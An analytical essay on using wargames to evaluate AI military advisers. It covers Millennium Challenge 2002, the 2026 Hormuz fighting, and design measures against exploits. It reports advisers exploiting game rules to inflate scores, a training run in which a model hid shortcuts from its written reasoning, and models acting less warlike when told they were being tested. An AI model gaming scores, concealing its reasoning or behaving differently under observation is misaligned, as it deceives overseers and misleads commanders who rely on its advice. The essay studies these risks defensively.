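The best-known dispute of this kind is about Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran that July and August. It cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes how Red, a country resembling Iran or Iraq, expected an American attack and struck first. Its commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, launched missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Within about ten minutes the American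 side, Blue, had lost 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The exercise's controllers refloated the ships so that it could go on.

Many people have concluded that the attack exposed a real weakness. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that obtains declassified documents, quotes an article by one of its fellows saying the game led to internal warnings about "low-tech warfare". Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, called it a disaster and said everybody had learned from it.

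The explanation of how Red's attack worked is plausible enough. An analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) suggests that Red's boats had made their movements look routine before attacking on a coded signal, and that the short distances in the Strait of Hormuz let them approach without revealing their targets. It adds that the attack needed close coordination, because if the American ships had been manoeuvring and Red had hit only one at first, the others might have defended themselves.

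The case against the result comes mainly from General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command. In a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said the live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast. The simulation copied their positions, which put the virtual fleet just off Red's shore instead of over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept shooting at civilian traffic. When a reporter asked about the cruise missiles that had caused most of the losses, Kernan thought the missing defences might explain the losses but said he had not been able to assess this.

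Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), explains that one fault kept Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. To correct for this, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare recalculated Blue's losses without the hits by air-launched missiles. Only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. This is evidence that the air-launched missiles did not decide the battle. But the officer kept the hits by surface-launched missiles and did not move the fleet back over the horizon, so he did not test Kernan's main explanation.

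Other unrealistic features helped Blue. Zenko notes that Blue had weapons the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, the year of the scenario. According to Van Riper's report, Control also let Blue's ships enter the Gulf unopposed before play began and forbade the mines and missile attacks Red had planned for that period. This probably both helped and hurt Blue, since it protected the fleet on its way in but put it where Red could then attack it.

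Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a critical account on a naval history blog, acknowledges that the official report does not blame simulation faults for the loss of the fleet. It also repeats an analyst's claim that the small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. This objection would be serious if the boats carried missiles, but in Zenko's version they carried explosives and the missiles came from elsewhere.

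A replay against a forewarned Blue could have helped show whether Red's attack was a real strategic insight. Blue repelled later attacks, but Anderson and Dilegge (2015), who had both worked on red teams connected with the exercise, report in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that Control removed some of Red's capabilities each time it restored the fleet, so nobody can tell how much of Blue's improvement came from learning. Kernan also told Van Riper that the real enemy would never have acted as he did, but this opinion about the enemy's character has no bearing on whether the attack would have worked.

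### What happened in the strait in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran provided some field evidence. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the region, said that on 7 May Iran launched missiles, drones and small boats at three US destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz and hit none of them. In a June article for the *Iran War Series* of CIMSEC, a naval think tank, James Jackson described the US interception record as nearly perfect.

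But the strait was still closed to normal traffic when he wrote, more than three months after Iran shut it. The fast boats had survived largely intact, and in April a swarm of them had seized two container ships (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August the retired Indian general Rambir Singh Mann concluded in CIMSEC's *Warfighting* series that the United States had won consistently at the tactical level but had failed to control the strait.

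The exercise was a poor forecast of what would happen to warships in this war, although Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* presents it as a forecast. The comparison is inexact because Van Riper attacked a fleet that was not yet at war, while the destroyers' crews in May expected trouble and had technology 24 years newer. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that such an attack would destroy an American fleet in ten minutes. The broader idea that cheap, scattered forces could deny the strait to a much stronger navy has held up well. Red's plan therefore contained a real insight, but the number of ships it sank in the game, 19, was a bad measure of it.

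### How far an adviser's reasoning helps

Reviewers can ask an AI adviser to write out its reasoning, just as they could question Van Riper about his plan. Sometimes the answer immediately shows whether the advice exploits a rule. When GPT-5.2 wrote in Payne's nuclear crisis game that there was "no future turn to recover", it gave reviewers a good reason to check the game's ending.

An adviser's silence about a rule is much weaker evidence than a mention of it. Suppose half of an adviser's unexpected wins are exploits, and its reasoning mentions the rule that helped it in 80 per cent of those cases and never in the others. If a reviewer finds no mention of a rule, the chance that the win is an exploit falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If the developers penalise such mentions in training, and the adviser then mentions the rule in only 20 per cent of exploits, silence lowers the chance only to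 44 per cent.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar effect in a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A reviewer who marks down every plan that mentions the last turn would be applying the same kind of pressure, although the shortcuts in Google's case were not wargame exploits.

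An adviser's reasoning is more useful as a list of things to check. If the adviser recommends seizing a ridge because the enemy's flank is open, developers can give it the same situation with the flank closed, then again with the flank open but four more turns left to play. If it still recommends the ridge when the flank is closed, but not when the game is longer, it was probably responding to the game's ending. These checks are quick because nobody has to play the games out. They show what changes the recommendation, not whether the plan is good, so a plan that passes still has to go through the other tests.

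## Designing exercises that resist exploitation

A staff can examine one surprising plan at length, but nobody can do that for every win in the thousands of games an AI adviser might train on. Designers therefore have to remove as many loopholes as they can before the games start. Researchers have tested only a few of the measures for doing this on wargames, notably playing without points and limiting an umpire's freedom. The evidence for varying the rules comes mostly from robotics, and the evidence for reserved tests comes mostly from programming. The case for follow-on games, recorded overrides, rotating umpires and design checklists rests on practitioners' judgement.

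### Scores that are harder to chase

A player who knows the point values can earn points by taking map cells that no longer have military importance. Organisers can prevent this by giving the adviser its mission in words and keeping the values secret, or by awarding no points. In Frank's experiment, support units stayed in better condition when cadets played without points.

Hiding the scoring can frustrate players. Weuve and colleagues warn that players who lose without knowing why tend to behave like bored players, who stir up trouble or drop out of their roles. Players also miss goals that nobody has stated. A sensible compromise is to state every goal and hide only the point values, so that a commander knows, for example, that a ridge matters but not that it is worth five points.

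An adviser that trains on the results can still work out hidden point values. Suppose holding the ridge adds five points, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 10. After 16 games, half of them with the ridge held, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5, so a human player could easily miss the bonus. After 1,000 games, the standard error is about 0.6 and the bonus is easy to detect. Hiding point values is therefore effective against people and against models that never train on the score.

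Credit for surviving forces discourages a player from using up his army on the last turn, though an adviser may respond by hoarding troops.

Organisers can also judge the reasons for a decision, not just its result, which helps them identify plans that won by luck or because of a quirk in the rules. Under NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, players should explain their decisions and organisers should record the reasoning behind each ruling. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) describes a Naval War College forum at which one speaker said that anyone who focuses on the adjudicated output instead of the players' decisions is looking at the wrong thing. Weuve and colleagues report Downes-Martin's estimate that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody records it immediately.

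However, if the reasons earn marks, an adviser will learn to write whatever reasons the graders like. Organisers can avoid this by leaving the reasons out of the score and using them only to decide which wins to investigate.

### Rules that change between games

Designers can borrow domain randomization from robotics and draw new values for uncertain numbers in each game, so that an adviser can't memorise the break point in a combat table. They can also vary the opening situation. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a crisis game that always begins with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position. China always wins such a game, and the players' choices reveal little beyond the starting conditions.

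Constantly changing the rules makes results hard to compare, because one adviser may have drawn easier rules than another. Suppose differences between sets of rules move scores by a standard deviation of 10, and luck within a game moves them by 5. If two advisers each play one game under separately drawn rules, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 15.8. If both play under the same draw, and the rules help or hurt them equally, it falls to 7.1. The staff would need five times as many games to get the same precision from separate draws, so it should always test advisers on the same draws.

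Human players have to relearn the game with each new version, and designers have less experience of how it behaves. Defense One (2025) makes the related point that AI in wargaming is fairly safe where people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous when they build a new system to explore a poorly understood problem.

An adviser might adapt by making a small attack on the first turn to find roughly where the break point lies, then counting strength points as before. Such probing is good practice in war because it reveals the enemy's strength, but in the game it could reveal how the designer rounds ratios, which has no equivalent in war. The adviser could also exploit anything that stays the same in every version.

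If movement and fire alternate in small steps, a column cannot drive past a gun before the gun may shoot. But if the game checks for fire after every hex, 20 units that each move six hexes need 120 checks per turn instead of 20. A computer can handle this easily, but people may struggle to. At the US Army War College, games with strict rules and laborious adjudication had mixed results, according to War Room. Even with these checks, an adviser might still use a worthless truck to draw the gun's fire.

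### Umpires who can refuse a move

An umpire with the power to refuse physically impossible moves could have stopped the tanks that crossed impassable ground in TigerClaw. That power should be limited to such moves, because an umpire who could also refuse unwise ones might well have stopped the infantry battalion from entering the marsh, and the staff would not have learned that the idea was partly sound.

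Weuve and colleagues warn against undocumented "hand waving" by controllers. A controller may wrongly allow an unrealistic move or forbid a realistic one, and if nobody records it, an analyst will misread everything that follows. A useful record would give the move, the result under the written rules, the controller's ruling and the physical reason for it. In a computer game, the staff could then continue play both with and without the ruling to see how much it mattered. If controllers refuse the same move in several games, the designers should change the rule that allows it.

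The umpire should question some moves even though they are possible. Burns and colleagues summarise a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly about Cold War games in which officials played the leaders. In one of the few games where players used nuclear weapons, the Red team had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency order, and the strike went ahead without the players being able to give the final order. A member of the audience suggested that the game's mechanics might have produced this result and that Control should have asked Red to confirm. He added that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

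Free umpiring can close loopholes that nobody foresaw, but it makes the outcome depend on the umpire's opinions. In Epstein's experiment, language-model judges contradicted their own earlier rulings much more often when they ruled freely than when they could only adjust a rulebook number. Switching to another company's model changed outcomes about three percentage points more often than rerunning the same judge did, but nine games are too few to confirm the difference.

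Such changes can affect what an exercise appears to show. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and every repeat by a judge changed how often that finding appeared. Epstein therefore wants organisers to publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion and explain how they adjudicated the game. His experiment measured whether rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct, so an umpire who always used the same wrong table would have received a perfect score.

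A panel can dilute one umpire's bias. In wargamer Tom Mouat's method, members estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates together, and the panel uses the median. Mouat also records how far apart the estimates are. In Epstein's experiment, that spread did not predict which rulings were fragile, so organisers should not treat close agreement as evidence that a ruling is robust. British doctrine also recommends rotating umpires, which would make it harder for an adviser to learn one umpire's preferences.

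Organisers can show the umpire an adviser's orders without its arguments, so that the adviser cannot win by persuading the umpire. When there are too many games to watch, umpires could review the 50 with the highest scores, since errors in the game that inflate scores are concentrated there.

### Follow-on games and reserved games

Follow-on games, which begin with the forces and positions left by the previous game, discourage last-turn sacrifices in every game but the last. They also make advisers harder to compare, because an adviser that did well in the first game starts the second with an advantage. The staff can score the whole series, or have every adviser play the second game from each of the positions left by the first games.

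A reserved game is one that developers never use to train an adviser or choose between advisers, much as programmers keep a set of tests hidden. Testing an adviser on it can show how much of the adviser's success came from peculiarities of the games it practised on.

In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, the best of 1,000 plans had an expected score of 4.58, half of it error. The same plan would score 2.29 on average in a reserved game whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, so the drop would equal the whole error. If half of the error's variance came from something both games leave out, such as fuel, the plan would average about 3.4 in the reserved game, and the drop would equal only half of the error.

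Reserved games also become less reliable as tests with use. If developers test five advisers on one and keep the best, they have used it for selection, and a few more rounds would turn it into another training game. Developers need several reserved games and should retire each one after using it to make a choice. This takes a lot of work, because a reserved game is as hard to design as any other.

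The forces and geography in the games should differ enough from those of famous campaigns to make the historical answer wrong. Otherwise, an adviser could do well by repeating what happened, even if the campaign is disguised. In a set of Napoleonic games run by League and Dawson, AI players had France invade Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation on the map.

An adviser may also behave differently if it recognises a reserved game as a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) compared the judgements of 20 models with and without a statement that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether their behaviour fits human values. Every model was less warlike on average with the statement. The study does not show that any model was being deceptive, but it recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones. Reserved games should therefore match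 ordinary ones in format, length and style of briefing.

### Game Element Analysis

Before choosing among these measures, designers need to know where their game is weak. Weuve and colleagues offer a checklist for this, called Game Element Analysis. They first tried recalling games that had failed, but decided this was too unsystematic, so they divided a wargame into ten elements, building on a list by Perla. For each element, they listed typical failures and questions for the designer.

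Suppose a staff wants to use *The Drive on Metz* to compare AI advisers, each playing the Americans against a program that plays the Germans. The staff might fill in the checklist like this:

| Element | Question | Answer for the Metz game |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Can this game meet them? | Dunnigan uses it to introduce beginners to wargames, not to rank advice |
| Scenario | Does it last long enough to show the results of decisions? | An attack on the last day has no aftermath |
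| Database | Where did the numbers come from? | One number covers everything that makes a regiment strong or weak |
| Models | Do they suit this use? | Advantages of +2 and +3 share a column, so the third point is free to go elsewhere |
| Rules and procedures | Are they realistic enough? | Every American unit moves before any German can react |
| Infrastructure | Does the equipment behave like the real thing? | Software delivers every order instantly and without mistakes |
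| Participants | Do the players suit their roles? | An adviser can learn the habits of a German side that always defends in the same way |
| Analysis | How will the staff collect its data? | The final score does not explain why a plan won |
| Culture and environment | How do the institution's habits affect play? | A staff that admires bold attacks may not question an adviser that always attacks |
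| Audience | Who will use the results? | A vendor whose contract depends on the score has a reason to study the table |

Some of the answers suggest easy repairs. The designers could interpolate between the columns of the combat table, let the sides take turns moving groups of units, continue the campaign beyond the last day and write several different German players. The first answer is more serious, because a game that teaches beginners how a combat table works may be the wrong one for judging advice, however carefully the staff repairs it.

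The checklist takes little effort and makes the staff look at every part of the game, but it finds only the problems somebody thinks of. Weuve and colleagues say their approach is "not, strictly speaking, scientific", and it is based on their experience as designers.

### Paying people to break the game

Their checklist does mention games that stop working when people play to win. A staff can look for this directly by paying people to win unfairly before it uses the game to judge anyone's advice. Goecks and colleagues proposed training agents to find faults in simulators, and software companies have long paid outsiders for finding security flaws. A playtest could combine the two:

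1. The designers freeze the rules and have officers play ordinary, sensible plans, whose scores become the baseline.
2. Two teams that took no part in the design receive the complete rules, including any hidden points. One consists of experienced wargamers, and the other trains agents to maximise the score.
3. A team that beats the baseline submits its orders, so that anyone can replay them, and names the rule it exploited.
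4. An officer and a designer correct that rule and replay the plan. The team's payment depends on how much of its lead disappears.
5. The designers repair the game, replay all the earlier exploits to check that none still works, and start another round.

Basing the bounty on the lead a plan loses after the correction discourages trivial reports. It also protects real insights, because a plan that still wins after the correction earns no bounty, and the staff can then run the tests they use for surprising wins.

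The overlap between the teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both missed. Suppose the wargamers find 12 exploits and the agents find 10, six of them the same. The agents have found half of the wargamers' 12, so if the teams search independently, the agents have probably found about half of all the exploits. That puts the total at about 20, and since the teams have found 16 between them, about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

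The playtest takes time and money, and repairs can open new loopholes, as they did in the *Traveller* tournament. If the list of exploits reaches an adviser's training data, the adviser can use it to beat any version of the game that the designers have not repaired. Even if the list stays secret, an adviser that searches longer than the testers did can find exploits on its own.

### A safety case before use

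Some researchers think wargames need safeguards beyond better design. In *Position* (2026), Matlin and Mark Riedl argue that nobody should use a wargame involving language models to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a clear, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. An auditable one would let outsiders check the evidence.

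Matlin worries that a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. The paper lists five failures that it says ordinary benchmarks cannot rule out: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. A bad result would then be evidence against an adviser, but a good one would not prove it safe. NATO's handbook similarly says that wargames in general are not validation tools by themselves.

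A safety case for an adviser scored by exercises might first limit the adviser's use, for instance to comparing supply routes but not to deciding whether to strike ports in mainland China. It could then present the playtest results, the drop in score between practice and reserved games, and the record of overrides. It would also have to explain why the exercises' remaining omissions do not matter for that use, which is the hardest part because no score can show it.

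Supporters of wider use have argued the opposite, though not in direct response to the paper. League and Dawson argue that people should judge AI players against human players, not perfection. Human games are expensive and hard to control, whereas AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the Australian practitioner James Moorhouse recommends thousands of quick AI runs to find the important branches of a scenario, followed by a few well-designed human games. In *ARI Calls for New Wargaming Czar to Modernize U.S. Military*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also expects AI to produce more realistic and varied scenarios.

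These supporters acknowledge some of the same risks. Moorhouse warns that models produce rulings that sound right but aren't, and he wants a way to validate them. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer, and only comparing the model with something outside it can reveal the bias.

Panda and Reddie raise a more basic objection in War on the Rocks (2026). They argue that treating wargaming as a search for the best strategy is a "category error", because its purpose is to study how people think. If they are right, an exercise score is the wrong measure of an adviser, however well designers guard against exploitation. League and Dawson reply that machines will increasingly help to make real decisions, so wargames should study them too. That is a good reason to include an AI adviser in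 a game, but it doesn't show that the adviser's score reflects the quality of its advice.

Comparing AI advisers with human players is a fair challenge to Matlin's demand for a safety case, since games run by people already influence policy without one. Those games can mislead too, as the Navy's Global game of 2000 did. Still, there are reasons to ask more of an AI adviser, which can search a game far more thoroughly than any officer and whose bad habits would affect every headquarters that used it. A staff could compare the adviser's results with those of its own officers on the same reserved games. That would meet League and Dawson's standard, but a safety case would still need to include a reason to expect the better player's advice to work in a war.
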